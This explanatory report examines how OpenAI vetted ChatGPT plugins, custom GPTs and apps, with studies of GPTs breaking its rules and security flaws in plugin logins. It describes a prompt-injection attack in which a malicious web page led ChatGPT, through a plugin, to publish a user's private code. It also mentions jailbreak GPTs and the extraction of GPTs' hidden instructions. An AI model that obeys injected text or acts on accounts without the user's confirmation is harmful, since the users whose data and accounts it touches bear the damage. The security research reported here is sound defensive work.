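# How OpenAI Vets Third-Party Plugins, GPTs and Apps for ChatGPT, and What Critics Have Found

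## What has OpenAI let outsiders add to ChatGPT, and how was each kind reviewed?

Since March 2023, OpenAI has let outsiders add products to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and it lists them in a catalogue inside ChatGPT. Some connect the chatbot to a shop, a travel site or a company's files. Others are ChatGPT with a set of written instructions added. OpenAI's usage policies apply to all of them. These published rules cover what people may do with OpenAI's products and include extra rules for anything a developer publishes. OpenAI says it reviews products against its rules, and it can remove a product after listing it.

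A listing in OpenAI's own store suggests to users that someone has checked the product, but critics have argued since the first year that the checking was thin. Security researchers Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) described a "frail review process" in *LLM Platform Security*, and others later found products that broke OpenAI's rules or exposed users' data.

OpenAI has used the word "plugin" for two different things, so the year matters.

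| Kind of product | Opened | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 plugins | March 2023 | Withdrawn in 2024 |
| GPTs | November 2023; GPT Store in January 2024 | Retirement due on 11 December 2026 |
| Apps | October 2025; open submissions in December 2025 | Current, as a part of 2026 plugins |
| 2026 plugins | 2026 | Current |

### The 2023 plugins

A 2023 plugin was a third-party web service that ChatGPT could call. The developer needed an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) and two text files. The API specification listed the requests the service accepted and the data each required. The manifest held the service's name, a contact address, a link to legal information and two descriptions, one for people and one for the language model. The service itself ran on the developer's server.

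Iqbal and colleagues traced what happened when someone used a plugin. When the user switched it on, ChatGPT added the plugin's description and its list of possible requests to the text the model was working from. If a later question seemed to need the service, the model picked a request, filled in the data fields and sent it. The travel site Kayak's specification, for example, had a field for the flight's origin, which the model was to approximate if the user had not given one. The model then used the server's answer in its reply. ChatGPT therefore sent whatever data the developer's specification called for and the model supplied, and it could add the user's country and state.

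OpenAI reported in its launch post of 23 March 2023, *ChatGPT plugins*, that its testers had found ways for unprotected plugins to send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The testers also managed prompt injection, which means placing text in content that a model reads so that the model follows an outsider's instructions. OpenAI gave these findings as a reason to go slowly. It started with twelve outside developers, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, and let others in from a waitlist. Iqbal and colleagues downloaded the store's 268 plugin manifests on 6 June 2023.

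OpenAI reviewed plugins in batches, through a process it called "largely manual". An early OpenAI documentation page described the process, and a Chinese blogger writing as 小胡说人工智能 copied and translated the page in *OpenAI最新官方ChatGPT聊天插件接口《插件安全审查流程》全网最详细中英文实用指南和教程*. A new plugin began "in development", when up to fifteen developers could use it and ordinary users could not. Its developer filled in a submission form and could expect an answer 14 days after the batch closed. Approval opened the plugin to a general audience, while a ban shut out everybody, including developers. The stated aims were safety, usefulness and a good experience, but OpenAI also said that for the time being it would favour plugins that felt "magical". The review was therefore partly editorial selection, and a plugin could miss a round without having anything wrong with it.

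OpenAI also set firm rules. Iqbal and colleagues list an encrypted connection, a confirmation step before a request that might change a user's data, and a ban on image generators from other companies. They thought the rules were insufficient. They also doubted that OpenAI fully enforced them, but they based this doubt on anecdotes and some developers' experience, and could not observe the review process from the inside.

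Developers' accounts are patchy but suggest that someone was reading the submissions. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What to do if your plugin is rejected, find help*, one developer attributed a rejection to example prompts written in German, at a time when OpenAI accepted only English. Another thread, *Plugin Declined by Trust and Safety Team with no additional note*, is about a rejection that came without a reason.

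OpenAI's handling of plugins after approval is more troubling. It said it would remove plugins that changed. But according to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by a developer in the first of those threads, ChatGPT fetched the latest API specification with every request, so changes reached users at once. Only changes to the manifest required the developer to go through the setup process again. A developer could therefore change which data the service asked for, and users would get the new version before any reviewer had seen it. OpenAI did catch some of these changes, if a participant in the second thread is right that it had removed developers from the store for changing their specifications. When developers openly resubmitted approved plugins, the plugins went back to "unverified", and some users mistook the red shield for a malware warning, according to *Plugin review status is causing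 lots of confusion*.

### GPTs and the GPT Store

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced GPTs, a much easier way to add something to ChatGPT. A GPT, or custom GPT, is a version of ChatGPT that a user configures for some purpose without retraining its base model, the OpenAI model it runs on (such as GPT-4o). The builder writes instructions in ordinary language, can upload files for the GPT to consult (OpenAI calls these "knowledge"), and can turn on tools such as web search. In *Introducing GPTs* (2023) OpenAI stressed that building one took no coding.

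Builders with some technical skill could also add Actions, which let a GPT send data to an outside service and get data back. An Action is essentially a 2023 plugin inside a GPT, and OpenAI let developers reuse their old plugin manifests to define one.

Builders cannot read users' conversations with their GPTs. User data reaches third parties mainly through Actions, which connect a GPT to an outside service. OpenAI's help article *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that relevant parts of what a user types may be sent to that service, and that ChatGPT may ask for approval first. OpenAI "does not audit or control" what the service then does with the data. More recently, builders could connect apps instead of Actions, and OpenAI gives the same warning about those. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,706 popular GPTs in February 2024 and found that about a third had uploaded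 files, but only 202, or 2.6 per cent, used external APIs.

The GPT Store, OpenAI's public marketplace for GPTs, opened on 10 January 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI reported that users had created 3 million GPTs, but this often-quoted figure includes private ones. OpenAI gave no figure for the store itself, so the only counts come from outsiders. The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024) cites third-party statistics showing more than 330,000 public GPTs in March 2024. Zhang and colleagues' category figures for GPTsHunter, an unofficial catalogue, add up to more than 460,000 for October of that year. Even the lower count is over a thousand times the number of plugins in the plugin store in June 2023, and too many to review by hand in fortnightly batches.

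OpenAI's help articles allow a fairly full reconstruction of the route into the store. By July 2026, according to *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, it ran like this:

1. The builder completes a public profile. On a personal account, OpenAI can verify the builder through billing details or through ownership of a web domain.
2. If the GPT has public Actions, the builder supplies a link to a valid privacy policy for each.
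3. Software may check the GPT against OpenAI's policies and sharing requirements. "May" is OpenAI's word.
4. If OpenAI blocks the GPT, the builder can change it and try again, keep it private or, in some cases, appeal.
5. Once the GPT is public, the builder can go on editing it and push the changes to users with an "Update" button. OpenAI mentions no new check at this point.

While an appeal is pending, the builder cannot edit or share the GPT but may still be able to use it privately, OpenAI explains in *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. OpenAI emails the builder the outcome. In the forum thread *Unable to create public or even link-only GPTs*, one builder with about 20 public GPTs complained that ChatGPT had started switching new GPTs back to private without notice or an offer of an appeal. This is a single account, and OpenAI's side of it is unknown.

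OpenAI learns something about who is publishing from the first two steps, but very little about what the GPT does. It can't tell from a billing name whether a GPT gives dangerous advice, or from a link to a privacy policy whether the developer follows it. The review therefore relies mainly on the automated check, any human review behind it, and users, who can report a GPT from its page.

The role of human reviewers is unclear. At the store's launch, OpenAI said that it used both human and automated review, but Zhang and colleagues wrote that a GPT needed no review before release. Both statements may describe the same process, since a builder whose GPT passes an automated background check might never notice it. When The Decoder asked in early 2024 how moderation worked, OpenAI did not answer at first. By late March it had replied with the same description it had given in January.

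In its launch posts and help articles, OpenAI does not say how many GPTs a person reviewed or what prompted a human review. It does not say whether reviewers read a GPT's instructions and files, held test conversations with it, or examined the services behind its Actions. It also does not say how many GPTs it refused or removed. When a Donald Trump chatbot disappeared from the store in January 2024, The Decoder could not establish whether OpenAI or the bot's creator had taken it down.

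### Why a GPT is hard to inspect from outside

Iqbal and colleagues could download the manifest of every 2023 plugin in the store and then request the API specifications from the developers' servers. The specifications showed what data each server requested, but not what it did with that data. With GPTs, researchers studying the store as a whole couldn't see either.

A visitor to the GPT Store sees a GPT's name, icon, description, category, capabilities and suggested opening questions, along with ratings and some details about the builder. The instructions and files stay hidden. OpenAI has a permission level that lets other people view a GPT's settings, but builders cannot choose it for GPTs in the store. Hiding the instructions and files protects builders from copycats, but it also means that a researcher who wants to know whether a GPT breaks the rules has to talk to it and judge from its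 answers. A GPT that follows the rules in many conversations may still break them in a later one. Zhang and colleagues got many popular GPTs to disclose their instructions in conversation, though they recovered the contents of uploaded files much less often.

The GPTs that researchers study can also change. A builder can edit a live GPT at any time, and when OpenAI retires a base model, it switches the GPTs that used it to a similar one, which may change their answers even if the builder has edited nothing.

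Outsiders also can't easily list what there is to test. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's store displayed only the top 16 GPTs in each of seven categories, 112 places in all, and offered no complete list. They had to rely on unofficial catalogues to find the rest. OpenAI is in a far better position because builders enter their instructions and upload their files on its platform.

Administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace can block outside GPTs altogether or allow only those they have approved, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. People with personal accounts have no administrator to do this.

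### Apps and the 2026 plugins

In October 2025 OpenAI went back to working with software developers, this time on apps. An app is a third-party service that runs inside ChatGPT, with its own buttons, maps or other visual elements in the conversation. Developers build apps with the Apps SDK, a toolkit that OpenAI based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard, created by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that lets a model call tools on an outside server. According to OpenAI's *Build with the Apps SDK*, the developer writes the code and designs the app's behaviour and interface.

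The first apps came from seven partners that OpenAI chose, including Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow. On 17 December 2025, OpenAI opened submissions to any verified developer and launched a directory, now called the ChatGPT Directory. By then, the technology news site VentureBeat counted dozens of apps. OpenAI said in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) that it would review every app before listing it.

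An app can receive data from the conversation and act on the user's behalf in the outside service. When a user connects one, ChatGPT shows which types of data the third party may get and provides the app's privacy policy. Disconnecting the app ends its access. VentureBeat noted at the time that OpenAI had not made its own role clear, including whether it keeps the data that passes between ChatGPT and an app.

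The 2026 plugin is a package that can hold MCP connections to outside services, written instructions called skills, or both. It works in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Publishers must first verify their identity. The developer then uploads the package as a ZIP file, and OpenAI reviews it before listing the plugin, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. A plugin with an MCP connection can send data to the developer's server, while one made only of skills has no such connection.

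### The retirement of custom GPTs

The 2026 plugins are also OpenAI's replacement for GPTs. On 17 September 2026, Medeiros (2026), in *OpenAI marca data para encerrar os GPTs personalizados no ChatGPT*, reported for a Brazilian news site that OpenAI had announced the retirement of GPTs. Personal accounts could already no longer create or publish them, according to an OpenAI help article quoted in an 18 August forum post in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create GPTs on 26 October.

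OpenAI has set the standard retirement date for GPTs at 11 December 2026. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and those with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027. The change affects every ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI's detailed timetable is written for Enterprise customers, and the company warns that arrangements on other plans may differ. Existing GPTs will keep working until their retirement date.

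OpenAI is offering to help builders turn their GPTs into plugins, which can keep the GPT's instructions and reference files and add connected apps. After migration, the original GPT becomes read-only. OpenAI cautions in its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* that people who use someone else's public GPT are not guaranteed access to the plugin that replaces it.

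## How many GPTs in the GPT Store broke OpenAI's rules?

Nobody has published a rate for the whole store. Researchers found eight rule-breaking GPTs in one sample of 1,000 and 459 in another sample of 782. The counts differ mostly because the researchers chose GPTs in different ways and used different definitions of breaking a rule.

### The rules for GPTs

OpenAI rewrote its usage policies on 10 January 2024, the day the store opened. The new version had three lists of rules: one for everybody, one for people building on OpenAI's technology, and one for the GPT Store (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). A builder who broke the rules risked a warning, limits on sharing or exclusion from the store.

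The GPT Store's own rules banned profanity in GPT names, as well as GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities". OpenAI has since dropped the companionship clause, but the other relevant rules remain in some form in its *Usage policies* (2026).

| Subject | Rule in early 2024 | Usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic companionship | No GPTs "dedicated to" fostering it | No such clause |
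| Academic dishonesty | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Impersonation | Forbidden without consent or a legal right | Forbidden |
| Political campaigning | Forbidden, along with lobbying | Forbidden, along with lobbying |
| Other people's intellectual property | No third-party content without permission | No attempts to infringe it |

OpenAI probably removed the companionship clause on 29 October 2025, when it moved to a single set of policies for all its products. The campaigning rule is now more detailed. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets a campaign use ChatGPT to summarise polling or help with a speech, but bans campaign chatbots that talk to the public.

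### What journalists found in 2024

GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules appeared almost immediately after the store launched. On 16 January 2024, Rizwan (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Rules Breached*, for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, that a search for "girlfriend" returned at least eight chatbots. A reviewer could have caught them by reading their names, which included "Mean girlfriend" and "Nadia, my girlfriend". BOOM's headline said they appeared within hours of the launch, while The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check* said two days. Both articles drew on earlier reporting by Quartz.

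An OpenAI spokesperson told Al-Sibai, of the news site Futurism, that the company had "automatic and manual systems" for enforcing its policies and removed offending GPTs "as we see them". Al-Sibai still found plenty of GPTs that broke the rules in a quick look through the store.

Political chatbots were a more awkward case because OpenAI was enforcing the same rule elsewhere. In January 2024 it cut off Delphi, a start-up that had used its models to build a chatbot of Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. OpenAI said Delphi had knowingly broken its rules on campaigning and impersonation. Around the same time, The Decoder tried a GPT in OpenAI's own store that imitated Donald Trump. Called "Talk with Donald - 2024", it described President Biden as a "total disaster" and suggested that the previous election had been rigged. A GPT that generated Trump-style tweets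 appeared in February, and political bots were still available in late March.

These bots had small audiences. Those for which The Decoder gave figures had between about 60 and just over 200 chats each. OpenAI may have regarded some of them as satire, but it didn't answer when The Decoder asked. According to a forum user's summary of the naming guidelines in *The GPT store will launch next week*, GPT names could not refer to public figures or use another organisation's trademark without permission. If that is right, a GPT called "Trump" broke the rules whether or not it was satire.

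In March 2024 the technology news site TechCrunch surveyed the store and found a wider range of problems. Business Today's *OpenAI's chatbot store struggling with spam and GPTs that go against rules* (2024) relays its examples:

- a GPT that drew monsters in the style of Pixar's *Monsters, Inc.*, and another that ran text adventures set in the *Star Wars* universe
- GPTs posing as Elon Musk, Leonardo DiCaprio and Barack Obama
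- tools that promised to get AI-written text past plagiarism and AI detectors, with one GPT steering users towards a $12-a-month service
- a GPT named "Jailbroken DAN", built to get around OpenAI's own restrictions

*GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Humanizer Pro, one of the tools for disguising AI text, ranked second in the store's Writing category. The article is less critical of impersonation, noting that many of the celebrity bots were obvious jokes and that OpenAI allowed a GPT to answer in a real person's style as long as it did not pose as that person. TechCrunch's survey collected examples, so it shows what kinds of GPT got into the store but not how common they were.

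For *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and ‘Expert’ Medical Advice* (September 2024), Gizmodo compiled a list of more than 100 GPTs that appeared to break OpenAI's rules and sent it to the company. OpenAI removed the pornography generators, the deepfake tools and the bots that gave sports-betting tips. But many of the others stayed up, including popular cheating tools and GPTs that offered medical advice. Some were on the store's front page. BypassGPT, a tool for getting students' work past AI detectors, had been there on 2 September and had more than 50,000 uses. It is hard to attribute this to the size of the store, because OpenAI could have checked the front page by hand in an afternoon.

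OpenAI told Gizmodo that it had acted against GPTs that violated its policies, and again described a mix of automated and human review. But OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* mentions trained experts only in connection with user reports. If OpenAI divided the work this way, a person may never have reviewed a GPT that passed the automated checks and that no user reported.

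### Builders whose harmless GPTs were blocked

Some builders say instead that OpenAI wrongly flagged or restricted their GPTs. The evidence is a handful of posts on OpenAI's forum, each giving one side of a dispute. In *My GPT "Sprite Me Baby" was taken down*, a builder says that OpenAI switched a GPT for drawing video-game graphics to private, and someone suggested that the word "baby" was to blame. In *Literally every new GPT or update I make false flagged*, another builder says that they could not publish anything without a warning about sexual content, and that they made a new GPT to test this.

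In a third case, the builder of a currency-trading GPT says in *False-flag of GPT and unfair removal of GPT from GPT store* that it was flagged for hate or violence after an edit to its instructions, which added a note that it did not offer backtesting (trying out a trading strategy on past prices). OpenAI's software therefore seems to have checked at least some updates to GPTs that were already public. The company's publishing instructions do not mention such checks.

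*These GPTs are downright deceptive*, a forum post by a GPT builder, contains both complaints. The builder had reported two GPTs for trading on other companies' names, including one that claimed to come from ChatGPT itself. The builder's own GPT had recently been taken down because its picture, a generic piano logo, might be "harmful". A filter that reacts to surface features could easily make both kinds of mistake, blocking a harmless GPT with a suspicious-sounding name and letting through a harmful one with a bland description.

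### Eight in a thousand

Such a filter is easy to avoid. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* that even if OpenAI banned the word "girlfriend", a search for "sweetheart" would still find plenty of virtual girlfriends.

Su and colleagues examined 1,000 GPTs and found eight that offered a forbidden service. Two were virtual girlfriends, two were about gambling, and the others were a Mickey Mouse bot, an academic-paper writer, a vulgar chatbot and an "Anti-Communist GPT". It is doubtful that the last one broke the rules, since OpenAI banned political campaigning but not political opinions. Su and colleagues found no GPTs that redirected users to malicious websites.

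Eight in 1,000 is 0.8 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of the store's overall rate. The study was mainly about security, so Su and colleagues favoured GPTs that could analyse data, run code or handle files, none of which a girlfriend bot needs. They found the eight by manual analysis and counted only GPTs whose service itself broke the rules, not every GPT that could be talked into a forbidden answer. Their automated attacks on the same GPTs succeeded far more often.

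Su and colleagues also suspected that the rankings of two GPTs had been manipulated. The store ranked GPTs partly by how much people used them, which gave builders a reason to inflate usage. They describe builders using scripts to send messages or forming groups to use one another's GPTs. A GPT called "Scientific Calculator" went from 0 to 25,000 conversations on 15 March 2024 but gained fewer than 50 reviews. "Tax Assistant" had a similar jump. Automated traffic is a plausible explanation, but a delayed update to the store's counter could produce the same pattern.

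### The 58.7 per cent study

The largest test of whether GPTs followed the rules is by Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, which they revised in 2026. They searched the store for keywords in three areas and tested each group against one rule:

- **Romantic** ("girlfriend", "boyfriend", "romantic", "relationship", "sex"), against the ban on GPTs dedicated to companionship.
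- **Academic** ("academic", "homework", "assignment", "exam", "research"), against the ban on academic dishonesty.
- **Cybersecurity** ("hacker", "hacking", "cybersecurity", "code", "coding"), against the rule on compromising other people's privacy.

The search produced 821 GPTs. Nineteen had no description and another 20 dropped out because of technical failures, which left 782.

OpenAI's model GPT-4o then read each GPT's title and description and wrote five direct requests meant to get it to break the rule. For example, a request might ask how to build a tool for monitoring someone's online activity without their consent. A program typed the requests into the ChatGPT website and saved the answers. GPT-4o judged each answer against a longer version of OpenAI's rule, which Rodriguez and colleagues had written because the original clauses were too short to apply consistently. A GPT failed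 if GPT-4o found a violation in any of the five answers.

The researchers also tried disguised requests, such as asking how a character in a story might impersonate a bank. They left these requests out of the main test because three human annotators agreed on which answers broke the rules only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

In total, 459 GPTs failed, or 58.7 per cent. The failure rate was 98.0 per cent for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4 per cent for cybersecurity ones. Popular GPTs failed about as often as obscure ones.

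GPTs broke the rules in quite different ways. Romantic GPTs engaged in affectionate role-play, and some linked to similar chatbots on other sites. One of the most popular academic GPTs was advertised as a tool for querying and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay on request. A cybersecurity GPT refused to help with a monitoring tool when told that the target had not consented, but helped when the request didn't mention consent.

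GPT-4o judged answers fairly well, agreeing with a human annotator on 39 of 40 in a separate check. But one adverse verdict fails a GPT, so the chance of wrongly failing it grows with each answer judged. If GPT-4o wrongly faulted one acceptable answer in 40, about 12 per cent of GPTs whose five answers were all acceptable would fail. Only 7.4 per cent of the cybersecurity GPTs failed, so its rate of wrongly faulting answers was probably lower than one in 40, at least on the privacy rule.

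Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later OpenAI expressed interest and pointed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which they considered unworkable for so many. Two weeks later seven of the reported GPTs had gone from the store, or 1.5 per cent of all the GPTs that failed. They included a simulated romantic partner and a bot that gave sexual guidance to teenagers. OpenAI had done much more with Gizmodo's list, so it could act on reports in bulk when it chose to.

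### Was the store's review to blame?

Rodriguez and colleagues also put the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, with no builder's instructions added. They managed this for 688 of the 782 GPTs. With GPT-4 as the base model, the results were:

| | GPT-4 failed | GPT-4 passed |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT failed** | 348 | 34 |
| **GPT passed** | 14 | 292 |

Plain GPT-4 also failed the requests sent to 348 (91 per cent) of the 382 GPTs that failed. Across all 688 sets of requests, the GPTs failed 55.5 per cent and GPT-4 failed 52.6 per cent. The results for GPT-4o were almost identical. Customisation therefore made little difference to the overall failure rate, and some of that difference may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently at different times.

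This makes the study weaker evidence against the store's review than the headline figure suggests. If OpenAI had removed all 382 GPTs, a student who wanted an essay could still have asked for it in ChatGPT's main window. OpenAI could have fixed that only by changing the base model, or by deciding that writing an essay on request isn't cheating in itself. OpenAI's *Service terms* make builders "solely responsible" for output based on their GPT's content, but builders can't retrain the model that produces it and can at best add an instruction to refuse.

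The comparison doesn't excuse the romantic GPTs. OpenAI's rule forbade people to publish GPTs devoted to romantic companionship, though it didn't forbid ChatGPT to play a girlfriend when a user asked. A reviewer could often recognise such a GPT from its name and description alone. Rodriguez and colleagues also found several romantic GPTs with explicit personas or advertising links that never appeared in the base models' answers. The builders had added these, and OpenAI's review was supposed to catch them.

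### What the headline figure can't tell us

The 58.7 per cent figure comes from a sample that Rodriguez and colleagues built by searching for words like "girlfriend" and "homework", where they expected trouble. They say that they did not try to cover the whole store, and a recipe helper or a logo designer had little chance of getting into the sample. The figure also depends on the mix of the three groups, and would have moved towards 7.4 per cent with more coding GPTs or towards 98 per cent with more girlfriend GPTs. OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless applies it to custom ChatGPT assistants in general.

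The test also didn't match the rules. The companionship rule applies to GPTs "dedicated" to that purpose, but the test measured what a GPT would say when pushed. A relationship-advice GPT that played along with one romantic request would fail, even if its builder never intended it as a companion. The academic rule has a similar problem, because whether an essay is dishonest depends on what the student does with it.

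Rodriguez and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound, since longer conversations or cleverer requests might have caused more failures. That is reasonable for the GPTs they tested, if one accepts their reading of the rules, but the rates aren't a lower bound for the store as a whole. Under today's usage policies, the romantic GPTs would no longer break the rules simply by offering companionship.

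### What would it have cost to check every GPT?

Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the answers for 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. At that price, screening the roughly 330,000 public GPTs that outsiders counted in March 2024 would have cost OpenAI about $4,200.

The real cost would have been higher, because the $10.06 leaves out the cost of running the GPTs, which would have had to produce 1.65 million answers for the whole store. It also covers only one rule per GPT, though OpenAI had dozens, and one round of tests, though builders could edit their GPTs at any time. OpenAI would also have needed people to check the results and hear appeals. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that a five-minute human review costs about $1.25 in wages. If the software flagged a tenth of the store, those reviews would cost about $41,000, ten times as much as the automated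 screening.

Even so, these sums are small for OpenAI, and only OpenAI could have done the work. When Rodriguez and colleagues built their system, an outsider with one paid account could send 50 messages every three hours, and at that rate would have needed 11 years. The researchers also acknowledge that automating the website broke OpenAI's terms of service, and OpenAI's current usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing".

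Wrongly blocked GPTs would have been a bigger problem than the cost. If nearly all of the 330,000 GPTs were harmless and the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of those, about 16,000 would have needed an appeal, like the sprite generator and the piano logo.

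## What security and privacy flaws were found, and could a review have caught them?

Researchers found login flaws in 2023 plugins that could have given strangers access to users' private files, and later found GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules by asking for passwords. A reviewer could have spotted the password requests by reading what developers submitted, but most of the login flaws would have shown up only in testing. One of the login flaws was in ChatGPT itself.

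### How a plugin login worked

Some 2023 plugins used OAuth to access a user's account on another service, such as GitHub, where programmers store code. OAuth is a standard login procedure that lets one service use a person's account on another without learning the password. According to a developer's list of OpenAI's review criteria in the forum thread *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, any plugin that took actions in the world had to use OAuth.

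For a 2023 plugin, the procedure went roughly like this:

1. The user chooses to install the plugin, and ChatGPT sends the user's browser to the plugin's website, along with a return address.
2. The user logs in there and approves the connection.
3. The plugin's website creates a secret code and sends the browser to the return address with it.
4. ChatGPT receives the code and uses it to connect to the user's account with the plugin.
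5. ChatGPT can now send the plugin requests on the user's behalf.

The code works like a password, so anybody who obtains it can get into the account.

### Three login flaws

*Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) described three ways this procedure had gone wrong. Carmel's employer, the security company Salt Security, reported one flaw to OpenAI in July 2023 and the others to plugin developers that September. It published the details on 13 March 2024, after the companies had fixed the flaws.

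ChatGPT did not properly check whether the user had started the installation of a plugin. An attacker could write a malicious plugin, begin installing it, stop once the plugin's website had issued a code, and send the resulting link to somebody else. The link led to OpenAI's website, so it looked safe. If the victim clicked it, ChatGPT installed the plugin on the victim's account without asking. The attacker could have written the plugin so that ChatGPT forwarded almost everything the victim typed.

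The usual protection is a random value that a service creates at the start of a login and checks at the end. ChatGPT's value wasn't random, so an attacker could have guessed it. Yaniv Balmas, Salt's head of research, said in TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* that OpenAI has since fixed this. No review of outside developers would have found the flaw, because the faulty code was OpenAI's. At most, a reviewer could have rejected the attacker's plugin for requesting too much data, but the attacker could have submitted a version that requested less data and changed its specification after approval.

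PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, had a more alarming flaw. Carmel demonstrated it on AskTheCode, a plugin for asking questions about one's code on GitHub. AskTheCode kept an account for each user and stored the credentials it needed to read that person's GitHub files. PluginLab's server gave out the secret codes for these accounts without checking who was asking. An attacker who knew a victim's email address could get the secret code for the victim's account and then read the victim's private files from the attacker's own ChatGPT account. Unlike the other two flaws, this one didn't require the victim to click on anything, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos*.

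SecurityWeek placed this flaw in AskTheCode, but Carmel explicitly attributes it to PluginLab and says it affected dozens of other plugins. PluginLab fixed it promptly and said its own investigation had found no compromised user data. A reviewer could have read AskTheCode's manifest and API specification closely without noticing the flaw, but a tester with two accounts could have found it by logging in to one and requesting the code for the other. Since so many plugins used PluginLab's framework, that one test could have protected all their users.

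Several plugins had a simpler flaw. In Carmel's example, Charts by Kesem AI, the login page did not check the return address. An attacker could send a victim a login link containing the attacker's own address. If the victim clicked it, Kesem AI would send the login code to that address, letting the attacker take over the victim's account with the plugin. Kesem AI has fixed this. Some other plugins checked only that the return address was on ChatGPT's website, which was not enough because an attacker's own plugin also had a return address there.

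This mistake would have been the easiest of the three to catch at submission. Every plugin's return address was on OpenAI's website and contained the plugin's identifier, so OpenAI knew which address was correct. Software could have tried a wrong address on each new plugin and flagged any login page that accepted it. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, told TechTarget that the mistake was a "well-trod problem", but thought some early problems were normal with a new technology. Carmel asked OpenAI to add a warning to its developer documentation, which explained how to set up a login but did not focus on security. OpenAI did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment.

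Nobody is known to have lost data through these flaws. Salt Security (2024) reported no evidence that attackers had used them, and Balmas called exploitation "very theoretical". Salt also sells API security, and its press release ends by inviting readers to request a demo. The release is more negative than the research. In it, Salt warns that GPTs "pose similar security risks as plugins", while Carmel, writing on the same day, called GPTs a major improvement because ChatGPT warned users whenever it sent their data to a third party. Salt said it had also found vulnerabilities in GPTs but gave no details at the time.

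OpenAI stopped new plugin installations on 19 March 2024, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. This was six days after Salt published its findings, but GPTs were already replacing the 2023 plugins.

### The plugin that OpenAI removed

Iqbal and colleagues had looked at the plugin store more broadly in 2023. They catalogued ways in which plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, then read plugins' manifests and specifications and tried plugins out to see which attacks were possible. They found plugins that could steal login details or chat histories, or pass themselves off as other plugins. They stress that they showed only what these plugins could do, and did not investigate whether any plugin was doing it.

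One approved plugin acted on a user's account without permission. Chat with Code connected ChatGPT to GitHub and could make changes there. *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that a malicious web page could get ChatGPT to make a user's private code public through the plugin. This attack, a prompt injection, worked because the plugin did not require the user to confirm the change. OpenAI had let the plugin into its store even though its published criteria said it would reject plugins that acted without confirmation.

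The blogger found the problem by downloading the details of all 445 approved plugins, picking out the 51 that used OAuth, and trying a few. Several were vulnerable to this kind of attack. The blogger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times and received little or no response.

OpenAI eventually removed Chat with Code, but probably because of publicity, and other vulnerable plugins stayed up. A Reddit user had complained that ChatGPT unexpectedly posted something on GitHub, apparently by accident, while the plugin was switched on. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A few hours later, OpenAI took the plugin down for breaking the confirmation rule, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*.

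A reviewer could have caught this flaw in minutes by asking the plugin to change something and seeing whether a confirmation appeared. The blogger wanted OpenAI to enforce its review and to build protection into ChatGPT itself, so that users would not have to rely on every developer to protect them.

### What Actions collected

Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) later studied the data that GPTs sent to outside services through Actions, in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*. They examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, which they gathered in May 2024, mostly through unofficial catalogues. They used GPT-4o to sort the data descriptions in the Actions' specifications into 145 types. In a manual check, GPT-4o chose the right type about 92 per cent of the time.

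Only 4.6 per cent of the GPTs had an Action. Of the Actions, 49.8 per cent collected five or more kinds of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Wu and colleagues call the collection excessive, but the count alone doesn't show that, because a flight search might reasonably need an origin, a destination, two dates and the number of passengers.

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tried to measure whether GPTs needed the data they collected. They had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, compare the data each GPT's outside service requested with the purpose stated in the GPT's instructions. Of 1,568 GPTs with outside services, they identified only eight that collected unnecessary personal data, such as email addresses, though a model that small may have missed some. But 738 of the GPTs, or 47 per cent, collected users' queries, and Wu and colleagues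 found almost the same share in their own sample. A query can contain anything the user types, so a GPT may receive sensitive information without specifically requesting it.

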